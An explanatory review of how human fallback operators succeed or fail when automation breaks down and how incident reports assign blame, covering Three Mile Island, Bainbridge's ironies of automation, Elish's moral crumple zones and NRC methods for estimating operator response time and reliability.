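# Can people step in when automation fails? Human error and blame in incident reports on critical infrastructure

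## What is expected of the human when automation fails, and what an incident report is

A fallback operator is the person whose job is to notice when an automated system fails and to correct or override it. Examples include control-room staff in power stations and chemical plants, airline pilots, drivers of partly automated cars, and engineers on call for cloud services. The automation handles routine operation, and the designers rely on the operator for the rest. An incident report is an account of what happened and why, written after this arrangement breaks down and harm follows. Its writers assign the event to causes such as a person, a machine, a design or an organisation, which is called attribution. The fallback operator is an obvious candidate because they were the last person who might have prevented the harm.

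Interest in the subject grew after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) count it among the events that made the label "human error" prominent, and describe the following fifteen years of argument among engineers, psychologists, social scientists and regulators. Investigators agreed on the central facts of the accident but disagreed about its cause.

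### Three Mile Island

On March 28 the station's second reactor lost its feedwater, the water that normally carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling loop. Two auxiliary lines should have supplied more, but closed valves blocked both. Pressure in the cooling loop rose, and a relief valve opened automatically to let steam out. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its summary that the instruments available to the staff indicated a closed valve while cooling water escaped through it as steam. A lamp on the control panel showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The control system had sent the command to close, so the lamp looked the same as it would have if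 the valve had closed.

No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core. According to an older NRC summary, *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, and that level was high. The inference would ordinarily have been sound, but the top of the pressurizer was open and steam was forming elsewhere in the loop, so water rose in the pressurizer while the loop as a whole was losing it. The operators believed the core had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. Later, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate because so much of the coolant had turned to steam. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the American nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, recounts that the operators still did not know they were losing coolant and shut the pumps down too. About half of the fuel melted before coolant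 flow returned.

These events can be described as operator error, since the operators throttled the emergency cooling while it was running. The same events can also be blamed on a control room that misled them, with a lamp that indicated a closed valve and a level reading that indicated plenty of water. Soon after the accident, the NRC avoided choosing between these accounts in a bulletin that listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures", including the closed auxiliary lines, the stuck valve and a pressurizer reading that may have led to wrong inferences.

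The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually known as the Kemeny Commission, weighed two explanations of the accident. Other investigators had already named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. They argued that the accident would have stayed fairly insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on through the early stages. The commissioners agreed, but denied that this identified the fundamental causes, and asked why trained people had not left the cooling on.

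Part of their answer was training, which may have been adequate for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents, so even senior operators could not work out what they were looking at. The written procedures for this kind of accident were also confusing, and an operator could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing. In the control room, some key indicators sat where operators could not see them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes (an alarm flood, meaning more alarms in a short time than an operator can read and act on), and the staff could not suppress the unimportant ones. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing on it directly indicated that together these meant the cooling water was turning into steam.

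The commissioners' best evidence was a memorandum written thirteen months before the accident by a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system. It concerned an earlier, similar accident in which operators had also mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and only luck had prevented serious consequences. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions resulted. When different operators make the same mistake in similar circumstances, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common, such as their training, procedures or displays, than the character of whoever was on shift.

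The Kemeny commissioners concluded that inappropriate operator action was "the major factor" that turned an incident into a serious accident. Many other factors contributed to that action, and the commissioners attributed these to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. They also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", which goes further than their evidence. An earlier near miss is a sign that the mistake could easily recur, but it doesn't prove that it had to. The rest of their reasoning does not depend on the accident being inevitable.

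### The steps of an intervention

An automation failure occurs when automation does not do what the situation requires. The equipment may break, as the relief valve did. It may work as its designers intended but have a flawed design, as with the lamp. Or it may meet conditions outside its limits. In a takeover, control passes from automation to a person. This does not always help. At Three Mile Island, the operators took over the emergency cooling from equipment that was doing what the situation required.

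Whether a takeover can succeed depends first of all on the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of a failure that a person could notice and the moment after which no action helps. Five steps have to fit inside it. The person notices that something is wrong, diagnoses what it is, decides what to do and acts, and then the system has to respond. In the simplest case, where the steps follow one another:

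*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ intervention window*

The last term is the time the physical system takes to respond. Water takes time to refill a reactor vessel, and a car keeps moving after the driver brakes. An operator can therefore do the right thing and still be too late. A designer who quotes only a person's reaction time leaves out several of the five terms, often including the longest.

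Much of the difficulty lies in the phrase "a sign that a person could notice". At Three Mile Island, so many alarms were sounding that everyone in the control room must have known something was wrong. The operators made their mistake at the second step, diagnosis. To recognize that water was boiling, they had to combine two separate readings, while the lamp and the pressurizer level both supported the wrong diagnosis. They had little trouble with the remaining steps, because the procedures could be read as supporting their actions and the controls worked. They acted in time, but their actions made the accident worse.

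The Kemeny commissioners' tentative explanation for a control room like this was that designers may have concentrated on large-break accidents, in which coolant escapes so quickly that operators have no time for significant action. A designer with that case in mind has little reason to think about what an operator can see. In a small-break accident, which develops slowly, the operator has time to act, and the outcome depends on the quality of the information. If the five steps take longer than the time available, nobody could have stepped in, however skilled. But having enough time doesn't prove that someone could have, so one still has to go through the steps one at a time and ask what the person had to work with.

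### Four kinds of account

Accounts of the same failure differ partly because people write them for different purposes. A *safety investigation* is an inquiry meant to prevent recurrence, not to decide guilt or liability. Civil aviation has an especially explicit rule to this effect in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) works. Paragraph 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and continues: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's manual for investigators (2015) requires any proceedings about blame to be separate from the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from ICAO's news site, explains that a state whose citizens were involved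 in an accident has the right to take part by appointing an expert, who can visit the scene and see the facts that the investigating state releases.

Governments often keep the purposes apart by giving them to different bodies. In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps the regulatory powers. *Sources of Failure*, a textbook chapter on incident reporting, quotes the president of the airlines' association, who in 1938 described a board that would "stand apart, to examine coldly and dispassionately" the work of other people. In practice the separation is incomplete, because the NTSB relies on manufacturers and operators for technical knowledge and names them as parties to its investigations. A Rand report that the NTSB commissioned, also quoted in the chapter, warned that these parties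 are likely to be defendants in lawsuits over the same crash, and that the board's findings have become important to such lawsuits. For chemical accidents, US law bars the use of the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits arising from its investigations, though lawyers and anyone else can still read the reports.

A *regulator's inquiry* serves the body that licenses and polices an industry. Within weeks of the accident the NRC set up a Special Inquiry. NRC's *Three Mile Island* lists its aims as determining what happened and why, assessing the actions of the utility's staff and the NRC's own, and identifying deficiencies in the system, so that the agency could fulfil its regulatory responsibilities. The agency's enforcement office separately published NRC's *Investigation into the March 28, 1979, Three Mile Island accident* (1979). Regulators know the industry and can order changes,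 but they may also have helped cause the accident, as the Kemeny commissioners thought the NRC had. *Sources of Failure* describes a similar case in Britain, where the official inquiry into the fire at King's Cross underground station criticised the close relationship between the railway inspectors and the managers of the London Underground.

Regulators must also consider cost, which can affect how they see the cause of an accident. The same chapter describes two British systems for slowing or stopping a train whose driver fails to react to a signal. In 1999 the rail network's owner estimated that the full version would cost about $2 billion and a more limited one about $310 million. If a driver passes a red signal and the train crashes, "the driver missed the signal" and "the line lacked automatic protection" may both be true, but the second is much more expensive to fix.

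A *company post-mortem* is an organisation's account of a failure in its own system, written mainly so that its engineers can repair the system and sometimes to reassure customers. Its writers have the best access to the facts and may have the most to lose from publishing them. The Babcock & Wilcox memorandum is a similar internal analysis. The engineer identified the hazard precisely more than a year before the accident, but his analysis changed nothing. The Kemeny commissioners called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people in the industry raised and even studied important safety issues, but the lessons did not reach those who most needed them.

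A *court case* decides whether particular parties are guilty or liable on the charges or claims before the court, and it may end without a ruling on what caused the accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reports that the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox settled their $4 billion lawsuit for rebates of up to $37 million on service and equipment over ten years, less than one per cent of the claim. In the criminal case, according to ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, the operating company pleaded guilty to a single count about testing and did not contest the others. It paid $45,000 in penalties and set aside $1 million for emergency planning in nearby towns. In 1996 a judge dismissed more than 2,000 further lawsuits. None of these outcomes established what caused the accident.

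### Probable cause, contributing factors and blame

The NTSB calls its main causal statement the probable cause. Below it, the board may list contributing factors, which are conditions that made the event more likely or worse. ICAO's rules allow investigators to list causes without singling out a main one. Its manual says they should identify "all immediate and underlying systemic causes and/or contributing factors". *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the order of a report: factual information, analysis, conclusions with the causes or contributing factors, and safety recommendations. The report should be published within twelve months if possible.

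The ranking matters because a hurried reader may remember only one sentence. If the Kemeny Commission had used the NTSB's form, it might have named inappropriate operator action as the probable cause and listed training, procedures, alarms and the unheeded memorandum as contributing factors. Another board could have used the same evidence to name the stuck valve and the misleading panel as the probable cause, with the operators' response as a contributing factor. Both reports would have been factually accurate, but the first would have done much more damage to the operators' reputations.

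The pilots' federation, IFALPA, would rather drop the word "cause" altogether. Its *Removal of causes in final reports* argues that the word, especially as a heading, oversimplifies an accident, and that readers confuse it with liability, which leads to punishment and compensation claims in spite of Annex 13. The federation prefers the Australian practice of writing about "safety factors" and "contributing factors". It has an interest in the outcome because accident reports often name the people it represents, though its argument does not depend on who makes it. An unranked list of factors helps protect individuals from being singled out, but it doesn't tell readers which factor the investigators thought mattered most or what to repair first.

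Woods and colleagues argue that attributing error to a person, a team or an organisation is "fundamentally a social and psychological process", and that investigators who find a mistaken action should ask what led to it instead of treating it as the explanation. Choosing a main cause is surely partly a matter of judgement, but some attributions are still better supported than others, because they rest on claims that other people can check, such as what the lamp was wired to and how much time the operators had. Blaming managers and designers instead of operators does not make an attribution objective, because hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, also affects judgements of organisations. *Sources of Failure* criticises investigators who decide that a company must have had a "pathological" attitude to safety because it had a severe accident.

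Any failure of this kind raises two separate questions. The first is whether the person could have stepped in. This depends on the window, the five steps and the information available at each step, and it can be answered at least roughly from recordings, displays and experiments. At Three Mile Island the operators had the time and the means, since they only needed to leave the emergency cooling alone, but the panel gave them poor grounds for doing so. The second question is whether the investigators have described the person's part fairly, which depends on their wording, their ranking of causes and their purpose in writing. A good answer to the first question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the second, so investigators may overlook a real chance that an operator missed, or blame an operator who never had one. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the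 position of a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

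## Theories of why people fail as a backup and why they get the blame

Designers automate a process partly because they distrust the people who run it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder, and that people's contribution matters more as the automation gets more advanced. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

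### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who sees operators as unreliable automates as many tasks as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an odd assortment with little support for any of them. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge's central claim is that people who only watch gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to take over.

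One reason people fail as a backup is that manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the last adjustment. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

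Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone gives them little they can use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will see a failure about once every five and a half years. If the controller were ten times more reliable, the operator might never see one.

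An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Someone in manual control keeps a running picture of it, which takes time to build and consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has been watching rather than controlling lacks much of this picture, a state researchers call being *out of the loop*. They must either act on very little information or spend part of the intervention window catching up.

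Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. She concluded that alarms have to alert operators to problems, which leaves open who would notice if the alarms failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. If the owner installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot confirm each decision as it happens.

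Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a failing part keeps the readings steady until it no longer can, so operators see the first sign late and have less time to intervene. They also take longer to notice the fault if their vigilance is poor, to diagnose it if their understanding of the system's state is out of date, and to act if they are out of practice.

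Bainbridge argues that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is cheap and simple. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Slower failures leave time for well-rehearsed human responses, which operators can practise on a simulator or by taking manual control for part of each shift. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get so little practice at work.

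The paper is an argument rather than an experiment. Its claims about vigilance and about novice and expert control were based on studies, but its concern about later generations was a forecast.

### Complacency and loss of awareness

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. Bainbridge described this without using the word when she wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Checking less can be reasonable, although the word suggests a fault of character. Someone who inspects a sound controller every minute for a year uses up attention needed for other tasks. It is hard to say how much checking is right, and after an accident, any amount of checking that didn't catch the fault looks too small.

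Unlike a complacent operator, one who has lost awareness of the process may look at the right dial regularly and still not understand what the reading means for the rest of the plant. Reminders might get a complacent operator to look more often, but they won't do much for someone who has lost track of the process. That operator needs better displays or a more active part in running it.

These ideas led researchers to predict a "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. The prediction rests on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and critics doubt that it applies to complex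 real workplaces.

### Error as a cause and error as a symptom

Investigators who agree on how an operator came to fail can still disagree about what the failure explains. Some treat human error as a cause. They look for the action that fell short, and their remedies are to retrain or remove the person, tighten the rules or automate more of the work. Others treat the error as a symptom and ask what made it likely. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on error, credits the safety researcher Sidney Dekker with describing the change from the first approach, the "old view", to the second, the "new view".

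Woods, Cook and colleagues hold that error is a symptom. They point out that anyone who blames an outcome on human error is claiming both that what the person did just beforehand was unambiguously flawed and that it led directly to the outcome. Hindsight bias makes both claims harder to establish than they look, and it persists even when experimenters warn people about it.

In an early example from the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the controls of the B-17 bomber because it had an unusually high number of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and landing gear were identical and side by side, and pilots used them in sequence during the busiest part of the flight. Some pilots retracted the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. According to Read and colleagues, such errors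 virtually disappeared after his work and the studies that followed it. An investigator who looked no further than "pilot error" could have described each crash accurately but would have had no reason to change the switches.

Removing the person can also fail to fix the problem. Woods and colleagues recall that in 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found wide differences among observers, because the method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a clock with what they saw through a telescope. A new assistant would not have solved this problem, which required a better method.

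Some writers take the symptom view further. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, recommends generally assuming that operators act in good faith and judge as well as they can on the information they have. It adds that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Assuming good faith is a sensible starting point because it leads investigators to examine the displays and the workload. Read and colleagues go beyond this, inferring from systems thinking that accidents cannot be attributed to any individual component, people included. That rules out, before anyone has examined the evidence, the possible finding that an accident was attributable to one person or component.

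### The moral crumple zone

An operator can have a good excuse and still be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest person takes the blame.

Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, while formal responsibility often stays with one person. US regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Engineers then ask this person to step in at the last minute, which people do badly, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. When an accident follows, news coverage concentrates on the person who was visibly there, and she thinks this view can pass into official reports and legal decisions.

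Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

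Elish adds that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, nothing was wrong with the autopilot on Flight 447, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. But the guidance she cites covers small aeroplanes and airships, and large airliners fall under separate rules, so applying this standard to Flight 447 needs better support.

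She also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign of trouble. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator was present and seemed able to intervene.

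Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage of a few famous accidents, so it shows that this pattern occurs but not how often. The fact that an operator was blamed also does not prove that the operator had little control. She herself writes that the Air France crew should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

### The case for naming the operator's conduct

Some operators are drunk or ignore a rule they understand, and an investigator who leaves this out misses a cause. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Elish treats the driver as a likely moral crumple zone, because the software had misidentified the pedestrian and Uber's system disabled the car's own safety features while the software was driving. But police also said that the driver had been streaming a television show, and in 2023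 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Bainbridge explains why a bored monitor's attention drifts, but deciding to watch television is a deliberate choice.

Comparisons between operators can also point to an individual's conduct as the cause. If hundreds of people use the same equipment under the same conditions and one of them is repeatedly in trouble, the equipment doesn't explain the difference. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a comparison provided the strongest evidence against blaming the individuals, because another crew had made the same mistake before.

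Accountability may also deter misconduct. A driver who expects to be held accountable for using a phone has a reason to put it away. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But deterrence works only on conduct that people choose. It can't help an operator who wrongly believes that a valve is closed, and it gives everyone a reason to keep quiet about honest mistakes. Deterrence is therefore a strong argument for accountability in cases of recklessness and impairment, but a weak one for slips and misreadings.

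Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. If the operator's error is a symptom of bad design, the bad design may be a symptom of a deadline, and the deadline a symptom of competition. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable in which designers and managers accused of causing an accident reply that they had followed their profession's rules, had budgets to meet and could not have known the consequences. The people who had defended the operator don't know what to say. A sensible place to stop is a condition that somebody can change, which will sometimes be a person's conduct.

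### People as a source of recovery

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, questioned in 1983 whether human error exists as a distinct phenomenon. As Read and colleagues recount, he proposed studying how people decide and act, on the understanding that their performance always varies. He later distinguished "Safety-I", the effort to prevent accidents, from "Safety-II", the study of how everyday work usually goes right, and saw the two as complementary. On this view, people are mainly a source of recovery, because the adjustments they make to keep work going usually succeed and only occasionally contribute to an accident.

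A successful rescue may never lead to an investigation, so incident reports over-represent the people who failed. This is a serious objection to learning about operators from the reports alone. But it would be just as careless to credit operators with every uneventful day, so someone has to count the occasions when a person's action changed the outcome.

### What counts as an automation failure

Such a count requires a definition of automation failure, and researchers don't agree on one. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that existing definitions are either too narrow or too broad. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automated equipment itself, so it leaves out accidents in which the equipment worked as designed. A broad one includes any misconception that a person has about the automation, and then almost anything qualifies. Researchers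 who want to test how people respond to "automation failure" are left unsure which failures to use. After reviewing three aviation events, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed these categories:

- *Elementary automation failures* are isolated faults, such as a loss of power to an automated function.
- *Systemic automation failures* arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions, as when automation carries on working from a faulty sensor.
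- *Human-automation interaction breakdowns* include cases in which the automation enters a mode that the operator does not expect or cannot see.
- *Human and organisational slips or misconceptions*, which they keep separate from the rest, include inadequate training.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes this scheme as sorting failures by their visible symptoms, and offers designers a complementary one that sorts them by mechanism. A *basic* failure is a breakdown in hardware, sensors or supporting power. In a *design-induced* failure, the equipment works as built, but its designers did not foresee the situation. For example, when a Boeing 737 MAX lost a door plug, the flight-deck door opened automatically on the loss of pressure, as intended, and blocked a lavatory door. *Coordination* failures occur when people cannot follow or override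 what the automation is doing, and *systemic* failures occur when several automated functions interfere with one another. The paper's test of success is whether operators have a real possibility of controlling the outcome.

Two other accidents, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, show how much depends on the definition. An automatic function called MCAS adjusted the trim to push the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. The designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for trim that moves by itself. But the same sensor fed other functions, so the pilots were already coping with a false low-speed warning, a shaking control column and conflicting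 instruments when MCAS acted.

Under the narrowest definition of automation failure, MCAS did not fail. A sensor broke, the software followed its rules, and the crew did not regain control with the expected procedure, which makes the accident look like the crew's failure. If the sensor counts as part of the automation, the automation failed because a component broke. If automation fails whenever it doesn't do what the situation requires, MCAS failed whether or not the sensor was part of it, because it pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was not stalling. The facts of the flights are the same under all three definitions. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person who saw the sensor's signal could have worked out that an aircraft climbing and accelerating normally was not stalling. The pilots' instruments did not display that signal.

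Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that a better taxonomy would settle such cases, because somebody would still have to decide whether the "system" includes people and organisations, and whose expectations it failed to meet. She also worries that labels affect who gets blamed. "Automation failure" draws attention to how engineers developed and tested the technology, and "human performance challenges" to the operator's training, but neither label does much to hold organisations or regulators accountable. Even a simple entry can be disputed, because operators who seem badly trained may have had an interface that was too hard to learn. Chiou would let categories overlap, and she accepts that an imperfect list could help testers look for hazards.

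In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw, a specialist in flight-deck design, thinks human-factors specialists should mainly specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still leads to a safety event. This advice is useful for repairs because it doesn't depend on how "automation failure" is defined, but even a perfectly clear display would not help a crew with too little time to act.

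### What evidence would contradict these theories

If Bainbridge is right, operators who regularly control a process by hand will take over better than equally trained people who only watch, and the gap will widen the longer the watchers go without practice. A central part of the argument would be wrong if people who had not touched the controls for years took over just as well. If complacency is a cause, operators should miss more failures as the automation becomes more reliable. Missed failures alone wouldn't confirm this, since operators could also miss a fault because it was badly displayed. The lumberjack effect would be in doubt if operators of highly automated systems coped with failures as well as operators of less automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning have challenged the effect along these lines, and Wickens and colleagues reply that it has not been properly tested in complex settings.

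If errors are a symptom of problems in the job or its equipment, a replacement in the same job should tend to make the same mistake, and changing the equipment should make that mistake less common. Errors that followed particular people from one kind of equipment to another would be evidence against this theory. If penalties deter people, deliberate violations should fall when people expect to be punished, while honest slips should stay about as common. If reports of mistakes fell but accidents did not, people would probably be keeping quiet to avoid the penalties.

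Elish's theory implies that operators of automated systems receive more blame than their share of control warrants, especially after sudden and well-publicised accidents. Experiments with mock jurors can test part of this by varying the automation while holding the operator's control constant. Finding that blame simply matched control would contradict her theory. Testing Hollnagel's view requires counts from ordinary operations, and the view would look much weaker if people rescued systems less often than they triggered failures.

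The taxonomies don't predict how people will behave, but several analysts could test them by independently classifying the same accidents. If Chiou is right, the analysts will often disagree, particularly about whether a confused operator had poor training or a poor interface.

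## How much time designers and rules give the human

Designers have to decide whether they can rely on a fallback operator before they know how the system will fail. They usually estimate how much time the operator will have and how much the operator will need, and leave a margin between the two. American nuclear regulators have set out this comparison in detail for fires.

### Time available and time required

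A nuclear plant has duplicate sets of the equipment that keeps the reactor safely shut down, and a single fire could disable both. For plants licensed before 1979, US rules give owners three ways to protect one set when both are in the same area: a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, a one-hour barrier with fire detectors and automatic suppression, or more than 20 feet of separation with nothing flammable in between, also with detectors and suppression. Some owners asked for exemptions and proposed to send an operator out of the control room to work the equipment by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide for the staff who judged such requests.

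The NRC measures the time available for an action from its cue to the moment when harm follows if nobody has acted. This is nearly the same as the intervention window, except that the analyst chooses the cue. An analyst who chooses a reading that nobody would notice in practice will overstate the time available. The time required consists of diagnosis time (examining the data and deciding to act) and implementation time (fetching tools and procedures, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked).

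If the time required is shorter than the time available, the action is *feasible*. The NRC also wants it to be *reliable*, which means that different crews can do it repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. An action that an operator completes in only one attempt out of three is feasible but not reliable. When an accident report says "the crew could have recovered", it may mean only that recovery was possible.

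Owners have to demonstrate the action without a real fire, so the guide calls for extra time to cover the differences between a rehearsal and a real fire. A door may be locked, a valve wheel may be stiff, or the operator may be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. Smoke may slow people down, and some people work badly in breathing apparatus. Some steps can't be rehearsed properly because turning the valve would disturb a running reactor. The NRC consulted a panel of experts in 2004 to help decide how much extra time to require.

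The guide also distinguishes preventive actions from reactive ones. Operators take a preventive action as soon as they have confirmed and located the fire, whether or not any equipment has malfunctioned. They take a reactive action only after something has gone wrong and they have worked out what it is. A preventive action therefore needs almost no diagnosis after the fire has been located, which saves a lot of time if diagnosis is the slowest step. However, operators will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

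The NRC expects a short analysis to be enough when the task is simple and several hours are available. When the task is complicated, or when tens of minutes at most are available, it expects much more rigour and concedes that a yes-or-no comparison may not be possible. The uncertainty in the estimates can then be as large as the margin.

The guide cites a 1994 industry standard that set the minimum times designers should allow for operators' safety-related actions. These times were meant to be longer than real operators would need to respond correctly. An assumed reaction time, such as the one Boeing used for pilots of the 737 MAX, offers protection only if it is longer than most people will need.

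### The diagnosis curve

Risk analysts usually want the probability that an operator will fail, rather than a yes or no, so that they can combine it with the failure probabilities of pumps and valves. For diagnosis they often use a time-reliability curve, which plots the chance that a crew has not yet worked out what is wrong against the time since the alarm. Swain and Guttmann provided one in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, completed in 1983. ASEP, a simplified successor, reused their curve.

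The handbook's numbers came largely from its authors' judgement, informed by the data available at the time. In a 2006 review of such methods, the NRC described the handbook's curve as generic. Analysts apply it to every condition and can adjust it using only a few factors. A crew with a clear alarm and a crew with contradictory readings are therefore given the same starting odds.

Another method, HCR/ORE, has an explicit formula for the curve, and analysts ideally fill it in with times from simulator runs at the plant in question. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives it as:

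*chance of no diagnosis in time = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]*

Here *T* is the time left for diagnosis after subtracting the time needed to act. *T½* is the median response time, by which half of crews have responded. *σ* is the spread of crews' times, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result into a probability. In an invented case with a median of 10 minutes and a spread of 0.7, 84% of crews would still have no diagnosis after 5 minutes. The figure falls to 50% at 10 minutes, 16% at 20, 6% at 30 and about 0.5% at an hour. The steep early part of the curve matters most to a designer because a difference of a few minutes there can decide whether most crews succeed.

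Researchers have also measured operators in simulators. For the NRC, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran ten exercises in a boiling water reactor control room simulator with 24 groups of operators from three utilities, and a computer recorded their response times and errors. The diagnosis curves in another NRC method came from simulator data on potentially serious accidents. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, also working for the NRC, checked ASEP against operators' requalification examinations. The check covered only the steps after diagnosis, so it could not confirm or refute the diagnosis curve.

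Simulator data are better than opinion, but crews in an examination know that a fault is coming, which makes it much easier to notice. It is also impossible to simulate every action in every accident. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. Analysts can also reach different answers about the same task, and the NRC designed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce that variation.

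### Adjusting for conditions

SPAR-H, a worksheet method, shows how analysts combine time with other conditions. As Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, explain it to NRC trainees, the analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for carrying out the action. The analyst then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, training, procedures and the quality of the displays. With everything else normal, the time factor for diagnosis has this effect:

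| Time for diagnosis | Multiplier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | none | 1 |
| Barely adequate (about two-thirds of the nominal time) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra (up to twice nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive (over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Other conditions can matter as much as time. Misleading displays multiply the chance of failure by 50, poor procedures by 5 and high stress by 2. A control room with all three, rather like the one at Three Mile Island, has a combined factor of 500. Multiplying 0.01 by 500 gives 5, which is impossible for a probability, so the worksheet has a correction for cases with three or more adverse conditions. With *F* as the combined factor:

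*chance of failure = 0.01 × F / (0.01 × (F − 1) + 1)*

The resulting probability of failure is about 0.83, so a crew that would normally fail once in a hundred attempts would now fail more than four times in five.

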